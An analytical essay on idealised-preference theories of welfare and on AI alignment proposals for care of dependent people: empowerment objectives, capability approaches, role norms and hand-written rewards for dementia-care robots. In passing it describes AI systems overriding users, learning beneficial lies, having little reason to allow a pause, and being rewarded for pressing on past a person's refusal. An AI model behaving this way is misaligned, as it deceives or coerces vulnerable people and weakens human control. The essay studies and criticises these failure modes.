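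Rosati also doubts that one adviser could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness. The adviser would have to change so much between the two that it would have no character of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that this shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible, and that Rosati's arguments work only against theories that require complete information. A theory could instead base a person's good on what she would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing.

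Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the stronger theory by treating personal ideals as part of what motivates someone. If the tactless friend wishes she were kinder, she has a reason to listen to a kinder version of herself. This reply is less useful for people who have never formed an idea of who they would like to be.

Shemmer asks how the adviser would decide what to recommend. If it wants the actual person to work hard while it enjoys leisure, its wish is no evidence of what is good for her. It needs good will towards her, but good will means wanting what is good for her, which is what the theory is supposed to define. He suggests requiring only that someone she has reason to trust could understand why the advice makes sense, even if she could not. For a woman with a learning disability, that person might be her sister. The standard would then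 need a surrogate as well as an adviser, and her sister may misunderstand her.

### Why a subjectivist should idealise

In 2005, the philosopher David Enoch asked why subjectivists, who think that desires make things good, should want to improve the desires first. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Similarly, improving someone's desires makes sense if they are a way of detecting what is good for her, but apparently not if they determine it. Enoch concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma, because actual desires give absurd results and subjectivism itself gives no reason to prefer idealised ones.

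Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that there is a fact to detect, but it is a fact about the option. To find out which ice cream she likes best, a careful taster clears her palate between flavours and varies their order. She need not think that one flavour is truly the best. These precautions ensure that she responds to the ice cream rather than to a taste left in her mouth. Similarly, a desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option.

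This answer meets Enoch's challenge, but it justifies less idealisation than Railton's adviser requires. It supports showing a person what an option would be like for her. It gives no reason to consult someone cleverer or more refined than her, unless those qualities are needed to see the option accurately.

Carlsmith argues that it can be hard to tell whether idealising a person would give them insight or corrupt their values. A fully informed version of Carlsmith would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. Suppose it wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirrors, in patterns that no present human could understand, and calls it a terrible mistake to create happy puppies instead. It may have seen something precious, or it may have become an alien. More ordinary influences raise the same doubt. If a novel turns most of its readers into egoists without telling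 them anything false, an altruist cannot easily say whether reading it would inform or corrupt her.

Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves have only the authority a person chooses to give them, and that people must partly create their own values. This is a reasonable answer for an adult who can make that choice, but if a person cannot, somebody else will decide which of her hypothetical selves counts. Sobel defends idealisers against the charge of rigging their theories by pointing out how hard it is to know what a highly idealised person would want. When the person is dependent, that same difficulty makes it easy for a relative or designer to substitute their own opinion for hers.

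### The ideal self and a disabled life

A forty-year-old woman who has had an intellectual disability all her life might work in a garden centre, swim on Fridays and adore her sister. A fully informed and rational version of her would have abilities she has never had.

Suppose this ideal self's life scores 100, hers scores 40, and a life scoring 0 is no better than no life. Measured from 100, her life looks like a loss of 60. Behavioural economists find that people typically feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains, so the loss would count as −120. Yet she considers her life well worth living, and she has never lost anything.

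The obvious correction is to have the adviser judge outcomes rather than gains and losses, and to give it an accurate model of how she experiences her days, which brings her life's score back to 40. A further reply to Sobel is that an adviser with such low regard for her life would still not advise death, because it would prefer to raise her to its own level. This sounds like a generous offer to someone without a disability, but it advises her to remove an impairment she may never have minded, and the lower score may reflect only the adviser's preference for pleasures that require its own abilities.

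Nobody can currently remove her impairment, so the practical danger is in how other people use the standard. If she develops pneumonia, a doctor who asks what she would want if fully rational may imagine a competent adult waking up in her situation. The doctor may then consider that adult's grief over a lost career and way of thinking instead of her own disappointment at missing her swim.

It is also unclear whose wishes the adviser would have. If she gained new abilities tomorrow, she would keep her memories and her love for her sister, but many of her new wishes would come from those abilities, as the labourer's wish for theorems did. If she had never had the impairment, she would have gone to another school, made other friends and probably done other work. Nothing in her present behaviour shows what that woman would want, so a system would have to rely on what women of her age generally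 want.

Whether either of them would be the same person depends on one's theory of identity. If identity depends on the living body, both might be. If it depends on memory and character, the first might be, but the second shares almost none of hers. Intuition is unreliable here, because experiments suggest that people think a change preserves identity better when they see it as an improvement. Anyone who sees losing her impairment as an obvious benefit may therefore too readily believe that she would still be herself.

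Even if the woman and her idealised adviser are the same person, the adviser may not value what she values. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's point that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Sobel meant everyone's limitations. A poet may value her work partly because she will die, and the woman may value her Friday swims partly because she needed years to learn to swim.

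### Newborns

A newborn baby can fare well or badly without having any view of her life. Lin, in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, uses this fact to argue against theories on which something is good for a person only if she has a cognitively demanding attitude towards it. On one such theory, something is good for her only if she values it, which includes believing that it is good.

These theories are plainly false of newborns. A defender may say that they apply only to people with the necessary abilities, and that something simpler, such as pleasure, determines how well a baby's life goes. Lin answers with the case of a boy called Baby. Suppose each of his days contains 10 units of pleasure and 1 of pain, so his welfare is +9 a day. One day he becomes able to value things, but for a while he doesn't value anything. The theory for adults now applies, and his welfare falls to 0 at best,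 although his days feel the same as before. Gaining an ability could hardly make his life so much worse, so Lin concludes that the theory is false of adults too. In *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017), Lin tests nearly every existing subjective theory against the case of newborns.

An ideal-adviser theory requires only the imaginary adviser to reflect, but it still has to say who a newborn's adviser is. Giving the baby more facts would make no difference, because she cannot take them in. An adult version of her would presumably want the baby fed and held. But if the adviser wants this because it is good for the baby, the adviser's wish doesn't explain why it is good for her.

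*In defence of welfare subjectivism* proposes that a person's welfare depends on what she judges to be good for her, or on her desires if she can't make such judgements. A broader version bases welfare on the most sophisticated kind of attitude each person is capable of, so a baby's good may be pleasure while an adult's is satisfaction with life on reflection. Both views cover babies and people with profound cognitive disabilities, but what determines someone's welfare still changes suddenly when she gains a new ability, which Lin objects to. A defender could reply that children learn to value things by valuing them, so nobody has the ability to value without having used it.

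The change is also odd in reverse. Suppose a man with dementia enjoys his food and his garden and can still value things, but no longer values anything he has. His welfare is 0 on a theory that ignores simple pleasures in anyone capable of valuing, and it rises to +9 when he loses that ability. A mixed theory avoids both jumps by counting everyone's pleasure and pain and adding whatever else a person values. It seems the better choice for a system that serves people whose abilities come and go.

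### Better information without new abilities

Sobel's ice-cream tester and Norlin's limit on information suggest a more modest standard, which corrects a person's understanding of her options without changing her abilities. This standard has precedents. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and that David Lewis required only that she imagine the options accurately.

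Suppose the woman from the garden centre refuses to see a dentist. A system could idealise her refusal in several ways.

| What the system changes | What it asks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Would she go if she knew that nobody would pull out a tooth? | She may not be able to understand every relevant fact |
| Experience | Would she go after a few painless visits? | The visits may change her preference as well as inform it |
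| Reasoning | Would she go if she could weigh a short visit against later toothache? | Nobody has seen how she would weigh them |
| The impairment | Would she go if she had no disability? | The answer may describe someone else |

Her supporters can test the first two changes by explaining the visit with pictures and letting her sit in the chair, but no experiment can test the last one. A designer should therefore start at the top of the table and move down only for a good reason.

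A woman with a cognitive impairment may be unable to connect a dental visit today with toothache in three months. Suppose the visit would cause her 2 units of distress, and an untreated tooth would cause 1 unit a day for 60 days. The visit would spare her a net 58 units, but she would still refuse it after the beliefs she can hold were corrected. A value learning system can make the forecast for her by predicting how she would react to each outcome. This respects what hurts and pleases her without relying on the preferences of a hypothetical, more intelligent version of her. The forecast has to include her fear if people take her against her will, and any lasting loss of trust in them. It also covers only what she will feel, so it could miss something she cares about for its own sake, such as keeping a promise to her sister.

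### Endorsement on reflection

Developers' instructions to chatbots already appeal to idealised preferences. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its chatbot to behave. It treats a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it herself. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

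The test gives different results depending on who does the reflecting. Suppose a woman with a brain injury asks a chatbot each morning whether to shower or eat first. A version of her without the injury would not need the help and might be dismayed by it. Railton's adviser would consider what she should do given the injury, and would probably be glad she had found something that worked. The chatbot should therefore follow the adviser's approach, which is closer to the modest standard.

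Other users cannot reflect on their reliance. A man with dementia may ask a chatbot twenty times a day when his wife is coming home. He has no considered opinion about this reliance for the chatbot to predict, so it would have to invent one. It may withhold comfort he needs if it assumes he would think like a typical adult who values independence, and it can justify almost anything if it assumes he would be grateful. Whether he grows calmer, still eats and still sees other people would be better evidence of what is good for him. The constitution allows the use of such evidence, because under it Claude should also draw on what people have long understood about being good for one another, including that isolating someone does harm.

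Since October 2025, OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, has included a rule that its models should support people's connections with the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. This rule can protect the man with dementia because it does not depend on what he would think. It may work less well for a housebound woman with no visitors, because repeated suggestions to call a friend could remind her that she has none. Either company's chatbot would need to know more about such users' lives than it can usually learn from a conversation.

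### Aspirations as a fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a standard that does not require a new estimate for each user. They argue that AI should follow people's aspirations rather than the preferences people reveal when they rate answers. Most people say they want an accurate and honest assistant, but they tend to reward one that agrees with them. Kazeev and Phan would therefore require every system to pursue competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Cultures and individuals could differ freely beyond that minimum.

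A fixed floor would protect dependent people without requiring them to form or express any aspirations. The rule about honesty may matter most to them. Kazeev and Phan point out that a system rewarded for good outcomes would learn to tell beneficial lies, such as exaggerating a treatment's effect so that a patient keeps taking it. People with impaired memory or understanding are especially easy to deceive. The proposal forbids such lies however much good they would do, but allows a system to choose its emphasis and timing as an honest clinician would. If the man with dementia is a widower, the chatbot could not tell him that his wife is at the shops, but it could ask him how they met.

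The paper argues for a position but does not test a system built on it. It measures competence against the user's goal, so when the user is a carer, the measure leaves out what the person being cared for wants. A chatbot that helps a tired daughter persuade her father to go to bed at nine could be accurate, honest, lawful and highly competent, even though he would rather stay up to watch a film.

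## Proposals that rely less on a rational chooser

Requiring a system to be honest and competent limits how it pursues an aim but does not supply the aim. Most schemes take the aim from a person's choices or from what an improved version of that person would choose. Several researchers have looked for an aim that depends less on anyone choosing well. This section uses one case to compare their proposals.

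Suppose a frail 86-year-old woman with mild dementia has a robot that helps her at home. At lunch she pushes her plate away. She may be full, have a sore mouth, dislike fish, feel too low to eat, or want to decide something for herself for once. If the robot used the Boltzmann-rational model, it would raise its estimate of how strongly she prefers not to eat, and after enough such lunches it might stop cooking.

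### Inferring goals as a form of care

In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Christian (2025) asks how closely AI alignment methods resemble care. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person sets incentives and the machine responds, much as a subordinate does to a manager. Inverse reinforcement learning is closer to care because the more capable party serves the goals of the less capable one, reversing the usual power relation. Even eighteen-month-old children work out what others are trying to do and help them, such as by opening a door for an adult whose hands are full. Training on many people's ratings instead produces a system that gives answers a focus group would approve of.

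Christian finds three gaps: a system that learns from demonstrations is limited to what people can demonstrate, much care is help that nobody asked for, and carers sometimes have to refuse a request or physically intervene.

Care should also accept people as they are and, where possible, leave them more able to manage without it. Christian illustrates the need for acceptance with E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a machine meets every human need but destroys strong babies because they would be unhappy in the life it provides.

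The essay suggests four grounds on which a carer may deny what someone appears to want. Each could justify pressing the woman to eat.

| Ground | How it might apply to the lunch | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The carer has goals of her own | Her daughter cannot bear to see her lose weight | It overrules her for someone else's sake |
| Her future self will be grateful | She will feel stronger next week | She may be dying, or may not remember the lunch |
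| Some of her goals are higher than others | She wants to be well enough for a family wedding | Somebody has to rank her goals |
| Some things are good for her whatever she wants | Food keeps her alive | Somebody has to decide what a longer life is worth to her |

Christian offers these four grounds as candidates and does not choose between them. That is reasonable in an essay, but a system that accepted all four would nearly always find a reason to overrule her. The grounds also do not limit how a carer may do so, whether by offering the plate again, hiding the fish in a soup or holding a spoon to her lips.

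### Increasing what a person can bring about

A robot may not need to know what someone wants if it can make her better able to get whatever it is. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that robots should increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how much her actions can affect the world around her. In a state *s*, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

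Here *A* is a sequence of *T* actions, $S_T$ is the state that follows, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state. The maximum covers every way she might choose her actions. If each sequence always leads to the same state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states she can reach, so four reachable states give 2 bits and eight give 3. In the paper's illustration, a robot controls four doors and opens only two, because the third is too small for the person and the fourth leads somewhere she can already go.

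The robot learns by trial and error and gets a bonus for putting the person in states where she has more empowerment. Calculating empowerment exactly is too slow for use with real people, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random continuations from each state and used the spread of their end points as a substitute.

The first test of the idea used a simulated person in a grid, with heavy blocks on all four sides of her. A robot that maximised empowerment always helped her reach her goal, in 4.8 steps on average. A robot that inferred her goal from a list of two also always succeeded when the list included her real goal, in 2.6 steps on average, but only 55% of the time when it didn't. It sometimes put a block on the goal, and she then stood beside the block, which gave the robot no further evidence about where she wanted to go.

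Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then steered a simulated lunar lander with a robot copilot. They landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training included the empowerment bonus and 17% when it did not. How much control they felt they had did not differ significantly after correction for the number of questions. When the bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover instead of landing.

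*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) develops a version for more complicated settings. Its measure, called effective empowerment, is the influence a person has through what she actually tends to do, rather than the most influence she could have. The system learns to make two predictions of the future, one using her latest action and one ignoring it. The robot receives more reward when the first prediction fits what happens better than the second, because her action then made a difference.

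The method was tested only with simulated human partners, in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together. In a cramped kitchen, the robot and its partner scored 91 with this method, compared with 39 when the robot inferred rewards and 69 when it acted at random. The method also scored highest in the other two kitchens.

### Why more options may not help her

A robot that maximised empowerment would probably leave the woman's lunch within reach so that she could choose whether to eat it. It would not need to know why she had pushed it away. But the meal also affects what she can do later. Suppose she will be able to reach eight states tomorrow if she eats and four if she does not. Respecting her refusal gives her 1 bit of empowerment today, for the choice of whether to eat, and 2 bits tomorrow. Feeding her against her will gives her 0 bits today and 3 tomorrow. Both options total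 3 bits, so if the meal's effect lasts a second day, maximising empowerment would mean feeding her against her will.

Effective empowerment protects her refusal even less. Under this measure, her freedom to decide counts for less the more consistent she is. If she refuses lunch 95% of the time, her choice can contribute at most 0.29 bits, because an observer could usually predict it without watching her. If she always refuses, it contributes nothing.

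Myers and colleagues recognise a related problem. A family that has a child gives up many possible holidays, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having the child for that reason. They prove that, under certain conditions, effective empowerment sets a minimum for how well people achieve their own goals on average. Although the method doesn't require a rational chooser, the proof assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational and that their possible goals cover all states evenly.

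The original measure also counts options that a person cannot use. A menu of sixteen dishes gives the woman 4 bits even if she has forgotten the first dish by the time she hears the last. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to correct this by asking how likely she is to attain each of many possible goals, given a model of how she behaves. If $C_g$ is that probability for goal *g*, slightly reduced for delay, her power with their preferred setting is

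$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^2$$

A single dish that she is certain to get gives her 0 bits. With two dishes, she has 0.70 bits if she manages to get the one she wants 90% of the time. If she manages it only 70% of the time, she has −0.03 bits, so in that case the robot should offer one dish. In general, the best menu has about $e^{\beta} - 1$ dishes, which is six at β = 2 and two at β = 1.

This is a sensible way to avoid overwhelming someone, but it makes her freedom depend on the robot's estimate of her reliability. If the robot sets β too low, it will stop offering her a choice, and then, as in the off-switch game, it cannot discover its mistake.

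Heitzig and Potham conclude that a robot following their theory would usually let someone pause it, unless she would lose too much power while it was off. The woman who relies on the robot to stand, wash and eat would lose the most, so it has the least reason to let her pause it. They suggest discouraging such dependence by making the system assume that it might fail at any time. Their proposal is still theoretical, and they call for independent researchers to look for its faults.

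### When the frail person is only a bystander

The robot may also be working for somebody else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how a robot that assists one person affects a bystander in the same space. They generated 400 small grids at random and compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the robot had acted at random.

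A robot that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27 to 56% of grids, depending on what the robot could do. A robot that inferred the user's goals did so in 49 to 96%. The 96% figure came from robots that could freeze the bystander for three steps, which they did when the bystander moved near the user. In other grids, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the robot left the box there because the user never needed to enter that corner.

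These were simulations with simple rules, but homes have similar bottlenecks. If the woman's daughter is the user, the robot may help her cook, clear up and leave on time, yet never move the chair that keeps her mother from reaching the fridge.

Yang and colleagues also tried a joint objective that adds the user's empowerment to the bystander's. In 106 grids where a robot serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved significantly less. They note that there is no agreed way to weight the two people.

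Heitzig and Potham propose giving extra protection to whoever has the least power. With their inequality setting at 3, no gain to seven other people who start with 1 bit each could justify reducing the woman's power from 1 bit to 0. This would help her greatly if the robot measured her power correctly, but someone still has to choose the setting.

### Opportunities that matter

The capability approach of Sen and Nussbaum also concerns what people are able to do, but it treats some reachable states as more important than others. Being able to eat well counts for much more than being able to put a plate on any of sixteen shelves. London and Heidari (2024) apply this approach to AI assistance and treat paternalism and domination as ways help can go wrong.

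Sen distinguished a person who fasts from a person who starves. They eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten. For the woman at lunch, the system would have to make sure that she could eat if she wanted to. It might arrange treatment for a sore mouth, serve something softer, steady the spoon or ask a neighbour to join her. If she still refused, she would be closer to the person who fasts, and the system would have done its job. This approach handles the case better than empowerment does, because it does not treat her refusal as a loss of opportunity merely for being repeated every day.

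Making a woman eat for her own good would be paternalism. Political philosophers commonly use "domination" to mean being subject to someone's unchecked power to interfere, even if that person never uses it. Suppose the robot that feeds her always respects her refusals, but her son can change a setting so that it feeds her regardless, and nobody would question him. She is then dominated, even though no one has forced her to eat. Inferring her wishes more accurately would not help, but requiring an independent person to approve the change might.

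Heitzig and Potham object that London and Heidari's approach needs a system that deeply understands what things mean to people, and that the list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile. Compiling the list seems less of a problem in a care home, where few people would leave out food, washing or company. The need for understanding is harder to avoid. If the woman no longer connects the ache in her stomach with the food in front of her, it is unclear whether a plate within reach gives her a real opportunity to eat. The system could remind her, but if reminders stop working, somebody has to decide whether it should aim to keep her nourished rather than able to eat, which reopens the question of paternalism.

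### Norms that suit a role

When someone leaves lunch uneaten, a human care assistant follows the rules of the job rather than working out what to do from first principles. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose something similar for AI in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that a reward function cannot serve as a general guide to a person's values, because it assumes that her preferences are complete, never change and do not depend on context or on other people. In their view, a system should instead follow normative standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a relevant stake has negotiated and agreed on.

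The norms for a mealtime assistant might require it to offer food the person likes in a form she can manage, look for a reason if she refuses, try again later, never use force or trickery, and tell a nurse after two missed meals. If she refused lunch, the robot would clear the plate, check whether her mouth hurts and bring soup at three. It could do this without estimating her β or deciding whether she really wants to eat, which makes the proposal attractive for people whose behaviour is hard to interpret. It would still have to learn some things about her, such as whether she prefers soup or toast.

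Roles can conflict, however. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that nurses may learn to emphasise holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians focus more on diagnosis and treatment. Both professions accept principles such as respecting autonomy and doing no harm. But a robot assisting a physician might concentrate on the woman's weight, while one assisting a nurse might concentrate on her distress. Averaging the two professions' preferences would hide this difference, so somebody has to decide which role the robot has.

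The requirement of agreement is harder to meet for people who cannot negotiate. Li warns that participatory methods leave it to communities to work out and communicate their values, so the result may depend on their social infrastructure. A woman with advanced dementia cannot attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire. The managers, staff, insurers and relatives who can attend may all benefit from shorter mealtimes. They could unanimously accept a norm that allows spoon-feeding after ten minutes, even though it applies only to people who were not consulted.

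People in the early stages of dementia could take part, and an independent advocate could represent those who cannot. Both measures would make it harder for the others to settle matters for their own convenience, though neither amounts to agreement by the woman herself. As in supported decision-making, supporters could also watch how she responds when a carer follows the norm, and ask for a change if she turns away more often. The daughter who prepares the food should have a say too because, as Kittay argued, arrangements for dependent people also determine what their carers have to give up.

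### A reward that designers write

Designers can also skip inference and write down what they think good care consists of. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated robot that helps people with mild or moderate dementia. In the paper's example, the person has to find three items on a shopping list and then pick out the right cash. At each step, the robot can do nothing, encourage her ("Keep at it"), give a hint ("Is there anything missing?") or give an instruction ("Check the recipe again"). If she has not completed a small part of the task after five attempts, the robot moves on to the next part.

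The reward follows two principles, which are to keep the person in a good mood and to give the least help that works.

| What happens | Points |
|---|---|
| She is forgetful, confused or disengaged | −1 for each |
| She is angry | −5 |
| Another attempt | −1 |
| Another step in time | −1 |
| She completes a part of the task | +50 |
| The robot skips that part | −10 |
| She completes the whole task | +20 |
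| She completes a part with no help, encouragement, a hint or an instruction | 0, −1, −3 or −5 |

The simulated person switches between the four unhelpful states with probabilities that the researchers based on earlier observations. The language model GPT-4o turns these states into speech and gestures and phrases the robot's replies. After training, the robot scored about 140 on average, compared with about 70 for a robot that chose its actions at random. It learned to encourage an angry person and to instruct someone who was both forgetful and confused.

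The best version also interrupted a person with none of the four problems to give her a hint, although the robot is supposed to help as little as possible. It learned to do this because its designers had assumed in the simulation that a hint to someone who is neither forgetful nor confused guarantees that she will be neither at the next step.

The penalty for helping is also small. It is 2 points higher for an instruction than for a hint, but another attempt by a forgetful person adds a penalty of 3, so the robot should give the instruction if that is sure to save one attempt. Someone who would rather take longer and do it herself would set these numbers differently.

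If the same reward governed lunch, it could not represent a considered refusal. The simulated person completes any part of the task she has started unless she is forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged, so not eating could only be a symptom of one of these states. The robot would encourage, hint and instruct until the woman ate or had made five attempts. Even if it could stop earlier, it would score more by continuing. Skipping lunch at once would score −10, whereas four angry attempts followed by a successful one with instructions would score 15.

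Rewarding completed meals might also lead to worse behaviour if the robot could do more than talk. Christian recounts how the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her younger brother use the toilet, and then found that she was force-feeding him water.

The values in the reward come from several sources. The levels of help come from a scale that occupational therapists use to assess how well people manage everyday tasks. The preference for minimal help reflects a professional view that people stay engaged by doing things for themselves, and that this may slow the disease. The researchers chose the numbers that determine what happens when these aims conflict. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score does not necessarily mean better care, and that neither people with dementia nor outside experts have evaluated the robot. They plan to involve both.

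A written reward has the advantage that other people can read it. A therapist or a daughter could object that the penalty for anger should be more than 5 points, which is much harder to do with a reward learned from thousands of ratings. They could also ask for a term that makes it acceptable to stop when the woman says no. The designer would then have to decide how many points her refusal is worth compared with a finished lunch, and the woman is unlikely to set that number herself.
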